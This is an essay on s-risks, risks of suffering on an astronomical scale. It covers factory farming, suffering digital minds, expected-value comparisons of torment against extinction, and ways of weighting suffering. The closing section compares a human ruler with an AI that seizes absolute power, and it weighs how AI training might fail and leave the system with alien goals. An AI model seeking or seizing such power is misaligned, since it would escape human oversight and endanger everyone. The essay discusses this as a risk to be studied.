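A ruler who wishes nobody any harm could still cause suffering on an enormous scale. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) divides risks of such suffering, called s-risks, into three kinds by their cause. Agential s-risks come from someone who wants to do harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat in a war. Natural s-risks arise without anyone's involvement, as when wild animals starve or fall ill. Incidental s-risks arise when the most efficient way to achieve a goal causes a lot of suffering, and the people responsible either don't care or would prefer a kinder method but won't give up the efficiency.

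Factory farming is the clearest existing example of incidental suffering. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens. Meat chickens typically live for about six weeks in crowded sheds and grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Neither the farmers nor the people who eat the chickens want them to suffer. Baumann thinks factory farming is too small to count as an s-risk, but he thinks new technology could produce something similar on a far larger scale.

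Some of this suffering continues even though people dislike it. In 2016, 78% of Massachusetts voters supported a law against selling eggs from hens in cramped cages. At the time, nearly nine in ten American hens lived in cages, because that was how farms produced the eggs people bought. Eggs from uncaged hens cost only a few cents more each to produce. A shopper who pays the extra improves the life of one hen at most, while a voter can change the rules for everyone. A ruler could also change the rules, so he might do better than shoppers have, but only if he knew about the suffering and thought it mattered.

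Farmed animals suffer because they are useful. Nobody would breed billions of chickens if people didn't want to eat them. An indifferent ruler might take land from citizens whose work had become worthless, but he would have no reason to breed more of them or keep them in sheds.

The decline of working horses shows the difference. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920, many of them pulling ploughs and carts, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Dog-food factories bought many of the unwanted animals, which should worry anyone whose work machines can do. But most of the decline came from farmers breeding fewer horses, and many of the horses alive today are pets. Losing their usefulness endangered one generation of horses, while people still need chickens, and every generation of them has suffered since factory farms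 began.

### Digital minds

If computer programs that can feel are possible, they could be useful in far greater numbers than chickens. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics website, says Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) is about the possible abuse and suffering of such "digital minds". A commenter on *New book on s-risks* thought that incidental suffering was the most probable kind of s-risk, and that the victims would most likely be digital minds because most future minds would be digital.

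Baumann suggests several ways this might happen. An AI could run huge numbers of simulated people to learn about human psychology or predict how a rival will behave. A ruler could fill realistic games with characters who feel what happens to them. Many AI systems learn from rewards and penalties, and since animals evolved to learn from pain, engineers might find that something like pain makes machines learn faster.

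The last suggestion needs care, because a penalty in a computer program is just a negative number. Suppose a program gets 0 points for a good move and −10 for a bad one. If each game has a fixed number of moves, adding 10 points to every move changes these scores to 10 and 0 without changing which strategy is best. It would be strange if this made an unhappy program happy. So we can't tell from the penalties alone whether a program suffers, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find out.

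This uncertainty makes digital minds especially vulnerable to an indifferent ruler. A starving citizen can tell him what is wrong, but a program's reports about itself are harder to trust. It may say that it is in pain because it was trained on millions of sentences by people in pain, or that it is fine because its makers trained it to say so. The ruler could therefore easily dismiss the question of whether it is suffering.

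### Whether optimised processes would suffer

Habryka has a good argument against worrying that the programs such rulers run would suffer. The ideal cow for producing meat would have no mind at all, because a mind uses energy and produces no meat. It would be a mass of muscle and fat cells, or more likely a factory. Similarly, he thinks, the ideal program for any purpose would do only what that purpose requires, and suffering exists because it helped animals survive and reproduce, which is not what these programs would be for. Even if the best program did suffer, a ruler who cared even slightly about suffering would find a way to avoid it.

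The replacement of horses by tractors supports Habryka's view, since a tractor pulls a plough better than a horse and doesn't get tired or feel pain. Chicken breeding is a less encouraging case. A study that raised old and new breeds on the same feed found that at eight weeks a 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and a 2005 breed weighed 4.2 kilograms. Breeding had made the birds more than four times heavier and more prone to lameness, but they could still feel pain. Breeders had to start with a chicken and improve it a little at a time, so they never got near Habryka's ideal.

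Meat grown from cells is still a tiny share of what people eat, more than ten years after a Dutch team served the first burger made from it. Habryka may be right about where technology ends up, but animals could suffer for many decades before then. If farmers kill 80 billion animals a year for another 50 years, they will kill 4 trillion in total.

AI developers train programs on what people have written and keep whatever works, rather than designing them from scratch for a purpose, so a program could pick up features of the human mind that it doesn't need. We don't know whether the capacity to suffer could be one of them. If it is, a superintelligent designer could presumably remove that capacity later, but only if someone asked it to.

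Habryka thinks that perfect admirers, or perfect enemies to conquer, would have little capacity for suffering left. This argument is weakest when the ruler wants real minds. A ruler who wants admiration might value it only from real people, just as a sadist wants real victims. A ruler might also love unspoilt nature and cover other planets with forests, without caring how many animals went hungry in them. He would not optimise that suffering away, because he wants the forests as they are.

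One commenter pointed out that a tiny amount of caring is enough to prevent suffering only if doing so takes very little sacrifice. Caged hens show that people may not pay even a few cents to prevent it, and a ruler whose w is zero for programs or animals would give up nothing to spare them.

### How the number of victims changes the sums

We can now put the outcomes together in an example. All its probabilities are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a secure ruler has a 78% chance of providing for ten billion people, a 20% chance of abandoning nearly everyone, and a 2% chance of tormenting people. Count each year of good life as +1, each year of torment as −10, and an empty world as 0. Abandonment also counts as roughly 0, since it would leave few people alive. The expected good each year is then

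0.78 × 10 billion = 7.8 billion

and the expected harm is 0.02 × 10 × V, where V is the number of victims if there is torment.

| Victims if there is torment | Expected harm a year | Compared with the expected good |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | about one four-millionth |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | about a quarter |
| 1 trillion | 200 billion | about 26 times as much |

If the ruler would torment only his personal enemies, the 2% chance hardly affects the result. If he would create a trillion victims, that chance almost entirely determines the result, and extinction would be better than taking it. Extinction and taking the chance are equally bad at 39 billion victims.

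But a kind ruler could also create new minds. If he created a trillion happy people, the expected good would rise to 780 billion, nearly four times the expected harm from a trillion victims. So the result depends on whether kindness and cruelty would grow equally with the ruler's power. Habryka expects kindness to grow and cruelty to stay small. The commenter who imagined a selfish ruler in a small bubble expected kindness to stay small too.

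The 2% may well be too high for torment on the largest scale. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. It says this is hard to know, because it thinks fewer than 50 people worldwide work specifically on reducing them. If the chance of a trillion victims were one in 10,000 instead of 2%, the expected harm would be 1 billion a year, and the good would outweigh it.

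### Giving suffering extra weight

The assumption that torment is ten times as bad as ordinary life is good was arbitrary, and some people would say torment is far worse. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the future in the example becomes worse than extinction at 390 million victims. If it is a million times as bad, that happens at 390,000, about the population of a medium-sized city. A ruler could then make the future worse than extinction by tormenting only people who already exist.

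Habryka considers such weights a mistake. He asked whether you would turn down a wonderful life because it included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. Most people would accept that life. A commenter replied that the comparison assumes endless torture is just many very short tortures added together. It also assumes that one person's happiness can make up for another's pain, as it might within a single life. Both assumptions are open to doubt. The second matters more here because a ruler's victims would get nothing from everybody else's happiness, whereas the person who suffers in Habryka's example also gets the wonderful life.

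Knutsson thinks it is right to drive a little too fast to get an injured stranger to hospital, even though it slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to do so just to make someone's pleasure more intense. He thinks creating a huge future population is more like the second case, because some people might face extreme suffering so that others could be happy. Those at risk can't consent, and they would probably not be the people who would have lived in the happy future.

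Most people accept some risks of this sort. Parents know that a few children have terrible lives, and they can't ask a child's permission before having it. But the risk is usually small, and they will love and look after the child. It is harder to justify imposing the same risk on billions of strangers who can't remove their ruler.

Knutsson also doubts that anything has positive value, though he doesn't rely on this in his argument. If he were right, every future with any suffering in it would be worse than an empty world. This would apply to the islanders of Tristan da Cunha as well as to people in a dictator's dungeon, so comparing futures with extinction would no longer help us tell good rulers from bad ones. His view wouldn't justify killing anyone, since he counts involuntary deaths as disasters too.

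A commenter on Habryka's essay would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible. He was less sure about a paradise for people who already exist, because their own goals matter. He could accept it if humanity chose to take the risk without anyone knowing who the victims would be, especially if people could opt out.

### A human ruler or an AI

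An AI, rather than a person, might take absolute power. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He finds current AI models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Companies train them to be like that, while evolution and everyday life have often rewarded selfishness in people. Someone who would seize control of the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals would have less reason to make anyone suffer on purpose.

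Davidson also gives reasons why an AI takeover might be worse than a human one. If an AI seized power, its training must have failed in at least one important way, so its makers may also have failed to give it good values. We know roughly what people enjoy, such as love and games, but an AI might turn the universe into something of no value to anybody. Like Habryka, he thinks a secure human ruler would have fewer reasons to hurt people. He expects later models to spend much more of their training on automated tasks, which could make them less kind than the ones he was describing. One reader objected that AI systems trained by trial and error often end up with goals very different from what their trainers wanted.

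Habryka takes the opposite view from Davidson. He would rather leave the future to what Putin would want after long reflection than to what a current chatbot would want if left to itself, because he thinks the chatbot's future would probably contain nothing we value.

An AI takeover might lead to an outcome closer to extinction, with less chance of either a very good future or a deliberately cruel one. Suppose an AI had a 50% chance of looking after ten billion people and otherwise left an empty world. Its expected value would be 5 billion a year, 2.8 billion less than the good expected from the human ruler in the earlier example. If torment is ten times as bad as ordinary life is good, the human would be the worse choice if his 2% chance of torment involved more than 14 billion victims. If torment is a million times as bad, the threshold falls to 140,000. This comparison favors the AI by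 assuming that it would never cause suffering. An AI that didn't care about digital minds could use them just as a human ruler might.
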